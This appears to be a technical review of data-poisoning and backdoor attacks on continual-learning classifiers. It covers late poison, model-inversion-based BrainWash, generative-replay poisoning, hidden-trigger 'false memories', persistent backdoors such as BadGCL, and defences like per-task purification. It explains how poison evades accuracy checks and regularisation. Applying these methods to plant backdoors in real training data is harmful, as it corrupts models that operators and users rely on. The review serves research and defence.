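Noise chosen only to hurt the target would also hurt other old tasks, because they share parameters with it. The attacker therefore also tries to keep the copy's outputs on those tasks close to what they were before. This requires data from all the old tasks, not just the target.

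Han and colleagues tested the attack on five MNIST tasks with shuffled pixels and poisoned only the fifth. The table gives the final percent accuracy on the task under attack.

| Fifth task's data | EWC, task 1 | EWC, task 2 | Synaptic intelligence, task 1 | Synaptic intelligence, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.3 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| Random noise | 86.6 | 93.6 | 91.5 | 95.6 |
| Noise aimed at that task | 60.1 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 56.2 |

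Random noise did little, so most of the damage came from the noise's design. A network trained on clean data with no protection against forgetting scored 80.6% on the first task. After one poisoned update, a network using EWC scored about 20 points lower than that.

The attack was fairly precise. When it targeted the first task under EWC, accuracy on each of the other four stayed within about two points of the clean run. It was less precise under synaptic intelligence, where targeting the second task also lowered accuracy on the first, third and fourth by about five points each. The second aim clearly reduced the damage to untargeted tasks. Under EWC, average backward transfer on the three untargeted old tasks was −0.072 without it, −0.020 with it and −0.013 with no poison.

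The results on Split MNIST are much weaker. EWC scored only 43.2% on the first task with clean data, so an attack had little accuracy to remove. Random noise lowered the score to 41.3%, and the attack lowered it to 38.3%. Under synaptic intelligence, an attack on the first task *raised* accuracy on the third from 30.1% to 42.4%. Han and colleagues attribute this instability to digits that share shapes, such as 1 and 7. They don't report how much the scores vary between runs, so the three-point difference between random noise and the attack could easily be chance. The drops of 30 to 40 points on shuffled pixels are too large to dismiss as chance.

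### With the model but no old data

Discarding the old data seems like it should hinder this attacker, because making a model forget 0s requires measuring how badly it does on them, which is hard without any 0s.

Abbasi and colleagues get around this by recovering substitutes from the model itself, a technique called model inversion. The attacker picks an old class and searches for an image that the model confidently assigns to it. Many images that look like nothing recognisable would qualify, so the search also favours smooth images, as photographs tend to be. If the network stored running averages of its internal activity during training, as many do, the attacker can also favour images that produce similar averages. The results only approximate the old data.

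Approximate copies of the old images are enough for the attack. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 5.2 percentage points without poison, 28.8 with poison built from recovered images, and 28.2 with poison built from the real old images. Cruder images, recovered without the extra preferences, still gave 23.6. Deleting the old data therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who had the model's parameters.

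With these substitutes in hand, the attacker's problem is one optimisation nested inside another. In simplified form:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{old}};\tilde{\theta}(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \tilde{\theta}(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}+\delta;\theta\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise added to the new images, within a fixed bound for each pixel, and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{old}}$ is the set of recovered images. In the inner problem, on the right, the operator finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the new data, including the noise. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the noise that makes those parameters perform as badly as possible on the old tasks.

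Solving this exactly would mean tracing how a change to one pixel affects an entire training run, which is impractical, so Abbasi and colleagues trace the effect over only a short stretch of training. They also omit the penalty against forgetting from their inner problem, because their attacker, unlike Han and colleagues', doesn't know which continual-learning method the operator uses.

### Reckless and cautious attackers

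The formula describes what Abbasi and colleagues call a reckless attacker, who doesn't care how well the model learns the new task. This attack works if the operator deploys the model without testing it. A cautious attacker expects the operator to test the model on the new task, so they also try to keep its loss low on clean images from that task.

The table shows results for EWC on CIFAR-100, with noise added to every image of the tenth and last task. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise could change each value by at most 0.1 (the smaller bound) or 0.3 (the larger). Backward transfer is in percentage points, so −5.2 corresponds to −0.052 in the earlier formula.

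| Noise on the last task | Backward transfer | Accuracy on the last task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.2 | 68.3 |
| Random, smaller bound | −5.1 | 67.0 |
| Cautious, smaller bound | −9.5 | 58.8 |
| Reckless, smaller bound | −12.6 | 51.0 |
| Random, larger bound | −12.2 | 57.5 |
| Cautious, larger bound | −24.7 | 42.2 |
| Reckless, larger bound | −29.1 | 25.5 |

A backward transfer of −29.1 is severe because it is an average over nine old tasks. But at the larger bound, random noise alone more than doubled the forgetting. It would have caused 7 of the 24 points that the reckless attack added to the clean run's forgetting. At the smaller bound, random noise had no effect, so the whole effect of about 7 points comes from the design of the noise.

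The cautious attacker isn't very well hidden either. Accuracy on the new task fell from 68.3% to 58.8% at the smaller bound and to 42.2% at the larger. An operator who has never seen the clean result might assume the task is hard, but one who knows roughly what accuracy to expect would probably investigate. The attack was harder to notice against memory aware synapses, another regularisation-based method. At the smaller bound, accuracy on the new task fell only from 62.6% to 61.4%, while backward transfer went from −1.8 to −5.8.

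The two attackers are named for their aims, which they don't always achieve. Abbasi and colleagues compared them on five methods, three datasets and both noise bounds. The cautious attacker left higher accuracy on the new task than the reckless one in 25 of the 30 cases. The reckless one left higher accuracy in the other five, presumably because both attacks are only approximate solutions.

Poison may work by moving parameters, so Abbasi and colleagues tested whether holding them more firmly would help. They trained EWC with a range of values of $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty. The attacker didn't know $\lambda$, but the poison increased forgetting at every value tested. Raising $\lambda$ above its best setting weakened the attack slightly but made the model considerably worse overall, so stronger regularisation was a poor defence. Pawlak and colleagues' test with a larger $\lambda$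 supported the same conclusion.

An attacker needs a great deal of control to get these results, because the attack alters every image in the new task. Abbasi and colleagues also tested poisoning only some of the images. Poisoning a smaller share did less damage, though they report that even a small share caused substantial forgetting. The attack also worked at each of the three points where they tried it in a longer sequence of tasks.

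### Without the model: damage that arrives a task later

Kang and colleagues' attacker can't see inside the operator's classifier or generator and can alter a task's data only while that task is current. This isn't strictly late poisoning, because the attacker adds the poison while the model is learning the concept, though the poison destroys that concept only later.

In the running example, the attacker alters the first dataset, which contains 0s and 1s. The attacker relabels some of the 0s as 1 and adds to each a faint pattern that a small network computes for that image. The classifier can fit all of this data by classifying ordinary 0s as 0 and patterned 0s as 1. Its accuracy on clean test images stays near 100%, so nothing seems wrong.

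The replay generator trains on the same data. Because the pattern differs from image to image, the generator mostly fails to reproduce it, but it learns to produce some 0s under the label 1. When the second task begins, the original images are gone and the classifier rehearses 0 and 1 on generated images. Some of these are 0s labelled 1 with no pattern to set them apart, which makes them ordinary label-flip poison.

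Kang and colleagues checked that generators lose the pattern. A fixed white square in the corner appeared in nearly the same share of generated images as of training images, but when the varying pattern was on 90% of the training images, only about 40% of the generated ones had it. A generator that copied its training data perfectly would defeat the attack, because every mislabeled image would keep its pattern and clean images would be unaffected. For the same reason, a buffer of stored real images should resist this kind of forgetting, although the classifier would keep the backdoor.

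In the main experiment on Split MNIST, 25% of each task's images had a pattern and a wrong label. Another 15% had a pattern and the right label, which trains the classifier to ignore a pattern made for a different image. Accuracy on each new task still reached nearly 100%, but it fell to around 25% once the model was trained on later tasks, whereas clean replay had kept it high. Flipping 25% of the labels without adding a pattern would have exposed the attacker, because it cut accuracy on the current task to below 20% from the second task on.

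The attack also worked on other data. One model learned to classify pictures of clothing and then handwritten digits. After the second task, its accuracy on clothing was 66% with clean replay, 17% with poisoned replay and 14% with no replay, so the poison cancelled nearly all the benefit of replay. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the old tasks fell to 0%, though even clean replay had protected old tasks less well on that dataset.

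The effect of a smaller dose of poison is harder to judge. With 5% mislabelled images and 5% correctly labelled ones carrying a pattern, accuracy on old tasks in Split MNIST stayed above 70%. But in another test at the same dose, accuracy on old tasks fell from 90% to 35% when the attacker's stand-in model had a different architecture from the operator's classifier. Oddly, the attack did more harm when the attacker's guess about the model was worse. Kang and colleagues don't discuss this, and the reason may be that the networks under attack differed in how easily they forget.

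The damage at the full dose is also larger than the balance formula predicts. After the fifth task, a classifier trained on clean digits disagreed with the labels of 24% of the generated images. That leaves about three right labels for every wrong one, so the model should still usually be right, and something else must be contributing. Kang and colleagues point out that the generator mixes up classes and turns the patterns into something like random noise. The gap between generated and real images, a likely reason for Liu and Ditzler's poor results with generative replay, may also matter. Screening the generated images with an outlier detector helped a little, but accuracy on old tasks still fell below 50%.

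### What could an outside supplier actually do?

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) questions whether attackers can get at training data. It argues that developers of large language models clean and control their data carefully, and that many papers on poisoning don't justify the access they assume. This objection is weaker for a company that takes data from outside suppliers, because the company has given them some of that access. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners (2025), a group of American and allied security agencies, name the data supply chain as one of three main areas of risk to AI data. A summary of their guidance, JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance on AI Data*, mentions the risk that a company relying on third parties will unknowingly take in data it shouldn't trust.

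Pawlak and colleagues observe that when a company trains once on everything, a single supplier can rarely poison a large share of the data. Continual learning divides the data into stages, and a small stage might come almost entirely from one source. In their main tests, the attacks of Han and colleagues and of BrainWash alter every new image, which is plausible only when one source supplies almost the whole stage. A company that mixes several suppliers in every update rules out those versions, but not Liu and Ditzler's attack, which flips 1% to 5% of labels.

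Old data is often easy to get. The supplier may have delivered the earlier batch. If not, anyone can write some 0s by hand or collect old spam, and BrainWash's results with recovered images suggest that rough substitutes can be good enough. Needing old data is a real obstacle only for concepts that outsiders can't observe, such as a rare defect on the company's production line.

The model is much harder to get. Pawlak and colleagues argue that a supplier normally has no access to it and doesn't know when the company will use the data. The attacks by Han and colleagues and by Abbasi and colleagues both tune their noise to the model's exact parameters just before the poisoned update. Neither group tested its attack with an outdated or approximate copy of the model, so we don't know how much of the damage would remain.

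Some attackers do know the model or can approximate it. Kluss and Bunzel mention malicious employees, intruders in the database and outside contractors who do the training. They also suggest that an attacker could build an approximate copy by querying the model. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, Liu and Ditzler note that each participant routinely receives the parameters. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a grey-box attacker who has a public pre-trained model but not the fine-tuning data. A company that starts from a downloadable model is exposed to such an attacker at its first update. After that, the company's model drifts away from the public one, and the attacker's copy matches it less and less.

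The threat also depends on how many updates a supplier can reach, so a supplier with a standing contract is more dangerous than one who makes a single bad delivery. Hu and Duan assume an attacker who knows the current model and dataset. They prove that regularisation-based methods offer no guarantee when the attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks. If the attacker reaches only a fixed number of tasks, however long the sequence grows, they prove that a defence based on comparing consecutive updates makes the model's excess error shrink towards zero.

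Perhaps the most important question is who assigns the labels. If the supplier does, they can flip labels without knowing anything about the model. They can also carry out Kang and colleagues' attack if the company uses generative replay and the supplier has provided data from the beginning. If the company labels the data itself, and does so accurately, neither attack works, and the supplier would have to alter the images instead. Simple corruptions such as blur need no further knowledge, but noise aimed at a particular old task, as in Han and colleagues' attack, requires the model's parameters, which an ordinary supplier is unlikely to have.

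## Can late poison stay hidden until a trigger appears?

Most of the attacks described so far lower accuracy on 0s and 1s, so an operator who kept some test images of those digits could notice the drop. A backdoor avoids this because the model makes mistakes on the earlier task only when a trigger appears. To create one, the attacker adds samples with the trigger and a wrong label to a later task. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, call the result a false memory, by analogy with people who misremember an event after hearing misleading accounts of it.

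Suppose the model always has to decide whether a digit is even or odd. It learns this for 0s and 1s from clean data. Much later, the attacker puts a small grey square in the corner of a few 9s and labels them even. The model still calls an ordinary 1 odd, but it now calls a 1 with a grey square even. Umer and colleagues describe this as making the model forget the first task, but they use "forget" loosely, since the model still has the old concept and the trigger only overrides it.

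### How the trigger takes hold

According to the balance formula, a 1% share of flipped labels does little harm while clean examples of the same class are present, unless the network can tell the flipped examples from the clean ones. A trigger, such as the grey square in Kang and colleagues' attack, makes them easy to distinguish, so the network can fit all the data by classifying ordinary images as before and giving the attacker's label to any image with the square.

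EWC's penalty may not get in the way either. Take a weight $w_{jk}$ that connects pixel $j$ to unit $k$ in the network's first layer. Its importance is the average square of

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_{jk}}=x_j\,\delta_k$$

where $x_j$ is the brightness of the pixel and $\delta_k$ is the rate at which the log-probability changes with the unit's total input. The corners of MNIST images are nearly always black, so $x_j=0$ and the weights from those pixels get almost no importance. Training can change them freely without affecting ordinary digits. Umer and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from EWC's formula.

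Against regularisation-based methods, the attacker can add the trigger to images from the later task, without needing any from the old task. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* describes replay as a natural defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it, because it keeps retraining the model on the old task. An attacker who does know therefore adds the trigger to images from the old task being targeted. These differ from the replayed images mainly in the trigger and the label, so the network has to rely on the trigger to fit both. However, a person looking through a dataset of 8s and 9s might notice a 1, even if the trigger is too faint to see.

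### Accuracy with and without the trigger

Umer and colleagues trained a network with EWC on five tasks. To attack the first task, they poisoned 1% of the training images in some or all of the later tasks. The table gives final accuracy on the first task, in percent.

| Data and poisoned tasks | No poison | Poison, no trigger in the test | Poison, trigger on half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
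| Shuffled pixels, tasks 2–5 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 68.6 |
| Shuffled pixels, task 5 only | 97.8 | 98.1 | 91.4 |
| Split MNIST, tasks 2–5 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 76.1 |
| Split MNIST, task 5 only | 98.1 | 96.4 | 75.1 |

Without the trigger, the poison lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points, and in three of the four cases accuracy was slightly higher than in the clean run.

The last column depends on how many test images carry the trigger, so accuracy on those images alone is more informative. In the first row, the model is about 98.0% accurate on the half of the images without the trigger and 68.6% accurate overall, so its accuracy on the triggered half must be about 39%. The same calculation gives 85% for the second row, so a single poisoned task fooled the model on only about one triggered image in seven when the tasks had shuffled pixels. Shuffling may be the reason, because it moves parts of digits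 into corners that would otherwise be black, and EWC then protects the weights there.

Later versions of the attack were much stronger. The 2021 experiments replaced the square with a frame too faint for people to see and poisoned 1% of every task after the first. Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, poisoned 1% of only the last task and got almost the same results. With EWC on rotated digits, accuracy on triggered first-task images was 9.7% in the 2021 experiment and 10% in the 2022 one.

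The next table gives the 2022 results for first-task accuracy, in percent. After the attack, every test image had the trigger except those already in the attacker's chosen class.

| Method and data | No attack | Attack, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 88 | 10 |
| Synaptic intelligence, rotated digits | 88 | 14 |
| Online EWC, rotated digits | 87 | 11 |
| Generative replay, rotated digits | 95 | 11 |
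| Generative replay, split MNIST | 96 | 46 |
| Generative replay, split SVHN | 63 | 14 |
| Generative replay, split CIFAR-10 | 81 | 40 |

The attack on rotated digits succeeded almost completely. About a tenth of the test images are 0s, which had no trigger, and the model classified nearly all the others as 0. On split MNIST, the model evidently still read the 0s correctly and classified almost every 1 as a 0, because its 46% accuracy roughly matches the share of 0s in that task's test images. Umer and Polikar instead describe that result as random guessing. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, they measured the attack's success directly and found that 98% to 100% of triggered images got the attacker's label. Accuracy on the other four tasks stayed within about four points of the clean run.

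The 2021 and 2022 results don't include the poisoned models' accuracy on first-task images without the trigger. The direct evidence that this accuracy survives comes from the 2020 tests with EWC. It probably survives the later attacks too, since accuracy on clean images from the other tasks barely changed.

All three papers also omit a useful control, testing triggered images on a model that never trained on poison. A faint frame probably wouldn't confuse such a model, but other triggers can. In *Attack on Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025) found that an early version of their trigger fooled unpoisoned models on 34% to 97% of images. A trigger like that is at least partly an evasion attack, which works without any backdoor. After they changed how they optimised the trigger, the rate fell to zero.

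### Why accuracy checks miss it

Backward transfer and accuracy on individual tasks are both measured on clean test images, so neither changes much when the model has a backdoor. Old test images would have exposed the attack in the *PACOL* experiments, where flipping 5% of labels lowered EWC's accuracy on the first task to 33%. In Umer and colleagues' backdoor tests, the same check would have shown accuracy of 96% or more. To find the backdoor, the operator would have to test images containing the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Monitoring the error rate after deployment won't help much either if the attacker rarely uses the trigger.

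Checking the training labels can help in some cases. In the class-incremental version of the attack, the attacker adds samples labelled 0 to a dataset that should contain only 8s and 9s, and a one-line rule could reject them. But when the only labels are even and odd, every task uses both, so the rule would reject nothing.

### Does later clean training remove the backdoor?

Umer and colleagues write that the model won't forget the false information over time. Neither their experiments nor those in the two later papers test this, because the last task always contained poison. The experiments show what a backdoor does immediately after the attacker plants or renews it.

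Later training can overwrite a backdoor, just as it can overwrite anything else a model has learned. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, then trained on clean data. All three failed after two or three new tasks. In an image of a dog with the trigger added, the trigger at first influenced the model most. By the end, the dog's face did, and the model no longer mistook the dog for a cat.

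Methods that protect against forgetting may also protect a backdoor, depending on what they preserve. EWC keeps parameters close to their values after the poisoned task, which could preserve the backdoor. Backdoors faded when Guo and colleagues used learning without forgetting, probably because this method preserves the model's outputs on new images, none of which had the trigger. Replay should preserve a backdoor if some of the replayed images contain the trigger. Those images could come from a buffer that stored some of the poison, or from a generator that learned a fixed trigger, as in Kang and colleagues' test with a white square. Replay from a clean buffer would not reinforce the backdoor.

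Guo and colleagues also measured how much a network's parameters change between tasks. On Split MNIST, the average change was 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for A-GEM, a method that uses stored examples. But even under A-GEM, some parts of a network hardly change. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the 200 neurons they selected as stable and important to the first task changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 random ones. Different tasks relied mostly on different neurons, so training on later tasks had little effect on the neurons used for the first.

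Persistent backdoors tie the trigger to stable neurons, and they reportedly achieve high success rates across six continual-learning methods. However, one version requires control over the training of a task, and the other requires tampering with the code that computes the loss, so an attacker who only supplies data can't use either.

### Backdoors that last

Nguyen and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed by only supplying data. They attacked prompt-based continual learning, in which a large pre-trained image model stays frozen and training on each new task changes only small sets of extra inputs, called prompts. Their attacker supplies the images for one class, doesn't know the victim's model, and alters at most 25 images without changing any labels.

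When the poison was in the first task, a method called L2P still responded to the trigger on 99.8% of images after 5 tasks and 98.2% after 20. For CODA-Prompt, which blends all its prompts instead of selecting a few, the trigger's success rate fell from 98.2% to 71.3%. Clean accuracy was never more than about a point below an unpoisoned model's. An older clean-label backdoor, not optimised for continual learning, faded sharply over five tasks in the same kind of system.

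Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, ran a much longer test. Their models classify items in a graph using both the items and the links between them. They split one dataset, CoraFull, into 35 tasks of two classes each, poisoned only the first task, and then trained on clean data. The table gives results, in percent, for a replay-based method after the last task. Attack success is the share of triggered items that get the attacker's label.

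| Attack | Success, task-incremental | Success, class-incremental | Clean accuracy, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78 |
| Eight ordinary graph backdoors | 50–55 | 3 | 14–19 |
| Latent task backdoor of Guo and colleagues | 83 | 3 | 39 |
| P-Trojan, designed for language models | 89 | 68 | 59 |
| BadGCL | 99 | 99 | 78 |

The ordinary backdoors had almost disappeared. Their 50% success rate is probably close to chance when the model chooses between two classes, and with 70 classes they succeeded only 3% of the time. They weren't well hidden either, since clean accuracy fell from 78% to below 20%. That is a surprisingly large drop for poison in one task out of 35, and it may mean that the older attacks were a poor fit for this setting.

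BadGCL lasts because it makes the backdoor resemble the knowledge that the operator is trying to keep. Li and colleagues explain this with the gap between two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\Phi(\theta)$$

The backdoor loss is low when triggered items get the attacker's label, the clean loss is the ordinary loss on the first task, and $\Phi$ is the difference between them. Protection against forgetting keeps the clean loss low, so if $\Phi$ is small and stays small, the backdoor loss stays low too. $\Phi$ changes slowly when the two losses have similar gradients, so BadGCL searches for a trigger that makes them similar. Li and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove an upper bound on the backdoor loss. The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound, which loosens as later training moves the parameters further.

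The same contrast appeared with a regularisation-based method. In the task-incremental setting, the ordinary backdoors ended with success rates between 47% and 54%, and BadGCL ended at 98%. So protection against forgetting doesn't preserve every backdoor, but it can preserve one that the attacker has designed to last. Even the most effective of five existing defences lowered BadGCL's success rate only to 92% in the task-incremental setting, and it reduced clean accuracy by eight points.

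BadGCL's attacker has complete control over training during the first task, so this is early poisoning by an insider. Late poison doesn't need to last as long. If an ordinary backdoor survives even one or two updates, an attacker who poisons the latest update can use it before it fades, and one who supplies data regularly can renew it. Nguyen and colleagues found that late poison worked slightly better. With L2P and ten tasks, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the poisoned class arrived in the first task and 99.9% when it arrived in the last, though the first figure left little room for improvement.

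### Purifying each task before the network grows

In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a defence meant to keep backdoors out. It starts from a frozen pre-trained image model and adds a small network, called an expert, for each new task. Each expert is frozen once it has learned its task.

When a new task arrives, the defence uses the frozen model to extract features from each image, then divides each class into two clusters. Images with the same trigger should have similar features, while genuine images of a class vary more, so the defence treats the tighter cluster as suspicious and keeps the looser one. It keeps the whole class if the class has fewer than ten images, or if the clusters are fairly even in size and the class isn't unusually large. It also flags any image whose label doesn't belong to the current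 task.

The new expert first trains on the images that remain. The defence then tries to recover some of the suspicious ones, since many may be harmless. It gives each the label predicted by the most confident expert. If the image's gradient for that label points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for a typical member of the class, the image goes back into training with its new label.

The gradient check is simpler than it sounds. For the part of the classifier that scores class $y$, the gradient is

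$$\nabla_{W_y}\mathcal{L}=(p_y-1)\,h(x)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the class and $h(x)$ is the list of features that the classifier receives. The factor $p_y-1$ changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so comparing directions is the same as comparing features. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this cancellation. The check therefore gives a second opinion from the expert's own features, but gradients add no separate kind of evidence.

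Finally, during use, the model sends each image to the expert whose class average is most similar to the image. Choosing the most confident expert would be riskier, because a trigger can make the wrong expert very confident.

Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of every task and tested three attacks, including the latent task backdoor, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Attack success never exceeded 1.2%, and clean accuracy was between 90.9% and 99.2%. They also removed parts of the defence to see what each contributed. These results are percentages averaged over three runs on CIFAR-100.

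| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 91.2 | 0.08 |
| No recovery of suspicious images | 91.4 | 0.14 |
| New experts, but no purification or recovery | 89.9 | 27.5 |
| Purification and recovery, but no new experts | 35.0 | 0.10 |

Purification seems to provide most of the protection against the backdoor, and adding experts prevents forgetting. Recovery made no clear difference here. In a separate test it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%, but that version didn't yet choose experts by class average. Perhaps either recovery or choosing experts this way can make up for the lost images.

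The comparison with other methods is less convincing because it uses one run of each, and the new defence made six passes through each task's data while the others apparently made one. Some methods with no defence against backdoors also did well. On CIFAR-100, for example, the simplest of the three attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time against ER-ACE, although its clean accuracy was just 58.8%.

The tests may also have made the poison too easy to find. In at least one, the attacker used the same target class throughout the sequence. In every task without that class, the poison has a label from outside the task, and the label rule catches it before any clustering. That rule wouldn't help when all tasks share the same labels, as in many of Umer and Polikar's experiments. Lin and colleagues didn't test that case.

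The clustering step depends on the frozen model representing triggered images differently from clean ones. Lin and colleagues say it may fail against subtler triggers or an attacker who shapes the poison to avoid detection, and they didn't test such an attacker. If the step misses poison and a backdoor gets into an expert, the backdoor won't fade as it did in Guo and colleagues' test, because later training never changes a frozen expert.

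## Does poison do more damage late than early?

Testing whether poison does more damage late than early means comparing the harm the same poison does in the first and last tasks of a sequence. Some of the evidence that seems to show that late poison is worse comes instead from comparing learning tasks in sequence with training on everything at once.

### In sequence or all at once

Pawlak and colleagues provide the best evidence on the first comparison. They blurred one of the two classes in a task, so the network could tell the classes apart by the blur alone. This is an example of what they call a bait attack. They also tested corrupting every class in the task. The table gives final accuracy, in percent, when the third of five CIFAR-10 tasks is poisoned.

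| Training | Classes blurred in task 3 | Tasks 1–2 | Task 3 | Tasks 4–5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Joint | One of two | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| Joint | Both | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 | 74.9 |
| Learning without forgetting | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | One of two | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Learning without forgetting | Both | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |

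Damage from blurring stayed within the poisoned classes in joint training but spread beyond them in sequential training. When one class was blurred, sequential training lost 18.5 points on the earlier tasks and 13.7 on the later ones, while joint training lost nothing on either. When both classes were blurred, however, joint training lost more across all tasks (18.2 points, compared with 2.7 for sequential training) because it misclassified nearly every test image from the poisoned task. This probably happened because the other eight classes were sharp, so the network could learn that only blurry images belong to these two, and all the test images were sharp.

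The same reasoning explains why one blurred class does more harm than two in a sequence. While the network trains on the third task alone, blur separates the classes only if one of them is sharp, and the network can then learn to label sharp images as that class. Pawlak and colleagues found that at the end of training it almost never predicted the blurred class and predicted the sharp one far too often, at the expense of the other classes. Some of the apparent forgetting is therefore a bias towards one answer, and the network may retain the old concepts better than its scores suggest. Pawlak and colleagues also plotted the network's outputs and saw a slight shift but no collapse.

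These patterns depend on the dataset and the method. On Tiny ImageNet, where the poisoned task had twenty classes, blurring all of them lowered accuracy on the earlier tasks by 10.5 points, while blurring half lowered it by only 5.5. The results for EWC on CIFAR-10 mean little because even a clean run scored just 11.6% on the earlier tasks. The bait attack lowered this to 3.7%, and blurring both classes raised it to 15.0%.

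The attack also requires corrupting nearly all the images of a class. On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of the images in half the classes did much less harm than corrupting all the images in those classes. Below about 90%, even the strongest corruption had a negligible effect. Presumably a few sharp examples of a class are enough to stop the network from relying on blur. Mixing five types of corruption also weakened the attack. In the *PACOL* experiments, by contrast, flipped labels caused damage at rates of 1% to 5%.

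These results do not show that late poison does more damage than early poison. Joint training has no early or late tasks, so comparing it with sequential training does not test the effect of timing. When the sequential model had a buffer of clean old images, poison that arrived just as late did not harm its other tasks.

### Poison in the first task

Pawlak and colleagues also tried the bait attack on different tasks in the CIFAR-10 sequence. Poison in the first task did by far the most harm to the rest of training. They consider this finding less important than it looks, because the operator has more control over the first task and the initial model than over anything that arrives later. That argument is fair for a company that collects its own first dataset, but less reassuring for one that starts from a model somebody else trained.

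The position of the poison also determines which tasks it can affect. In a sequence of five tasks, poison in the first can harm the four later tasks but has no earlier concepts to erase, while poison in the fifth can erase concepts from the four earlier tasks but has no later tasks to harm. Average accuracy over all five tasks combines these harms, so poisoning the first task can lower the average most even if late poison does more damage to old concepts.

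Degraded data early in training can do lasting harm even when plenty of clean data follows. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images and then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs (passes through the data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. They also blurred the images for a 40-epoch window at different points in training. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, and later windows did little or no damage.

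They traced this to which layers the network relies on. Blur removes the fine detail that the lower and middle layers normally learn to use, so the network comes to depend on its top layer. Training on sharp images again makes the network rely on its middle layers, but only if the switch happens early enough.

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of drop in a replication with ResNet-18, a common image network. Training first on only 1,000 images did more lasting harm than training first on blurred images. So a narrow first task can hold a model back even without poison.

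The kind of corruption also matters. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels did no lasting harm once Achille and colleagues restored the correct data, and replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. They describe permuted labels as a problem for the last layer only, which further training can fix. Later training on correct data might therefore undo early label-flip poison, even though it would not undo early blur. However, a fixed permutation of all the labels isn't quite the same as a few wrong labels.

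But these networks were later trained on clean images of every class, whereas in continual learning the old classes usually don't come back. That is probably why a late period of blur did no harm in Achille and colleagues' experiments but did in Pawlak and colleagues'.

When Pawlak and colleagues raised the weight on protection against forgetting from 1 to 10, the poison did more harm to earlier tasks. But the relative drop on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4, because a model that changes less also takes in less of the poison.

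### Poison after ten, fifteen or twenty tasks

Abbasi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the timing of poisoning affects damage to old concepts. They split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks of five classes, trained a network on them with EWC, and used BrainWash to poison every image in the tenth, fifteenth or twentieth task. The table shows forgetting immediately after the poisoned task, in percentage points averaged over the earlier tasks.

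| Poisoned task | Forgetting, clean | Forgetting, poisoned | Poisoned share of all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 17.5 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.2 | 14.6 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 14.0 | 5% |

Later poison did somewhat less damage to the average task. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking share of poisoned data. It isn't clear why that share would matter, because the operator has discarded the old data and the attacked update consists entirely of poison in all three cases. As the sequence grows, the penalty also has to protect parameters that mattered for more tasks, and the same noise has to damage nineteen old tasks instead of nine. The test can't separate any of these changes from timing. It also doesn't cover poison before the tenth task or show how much damage remains after more clean tasks.

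The later attacks did less damage to each old task but more in total, because the model had learned more tasks by then. Subtracting the clean run's average forgetting from the poisoned run's and multiplying by the number of earlier tasks gives a total loss of about 145 points over nine tasks, 174 over fourteen and 226 over nineteen.

### The learning rate can reverse the answer

Some systems update after every example while clean examples of the same concept keep arriving. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) let an attacker choose which positions in such a stream to poison. A linear classifier already trained on clean data then learned from 400 more examples. In one test, it had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The best position to poison depended on which errors counted and on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model.

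A simplified version with one parameter shows why. If a poisoned example arrives at step $t$ of $T$, its effect on the final model is roughly its gradient multiplied by

$$\eta_t\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-c\,\eta_s)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $c$ measures how strongly later examples pull the parameter back. Suppose the learning rate is constant and $c\,\eta=0.01$. A poisoned example at the start of a 400-step stream keeps only about 2% of its effect, so poisoning the end does more damage. Now suppose the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, with $c\,\eta_t=0.1/t$. The first example moves the model 400 times as far as the last and keeps more than half of its effect, so poisoning the start does much more damage.

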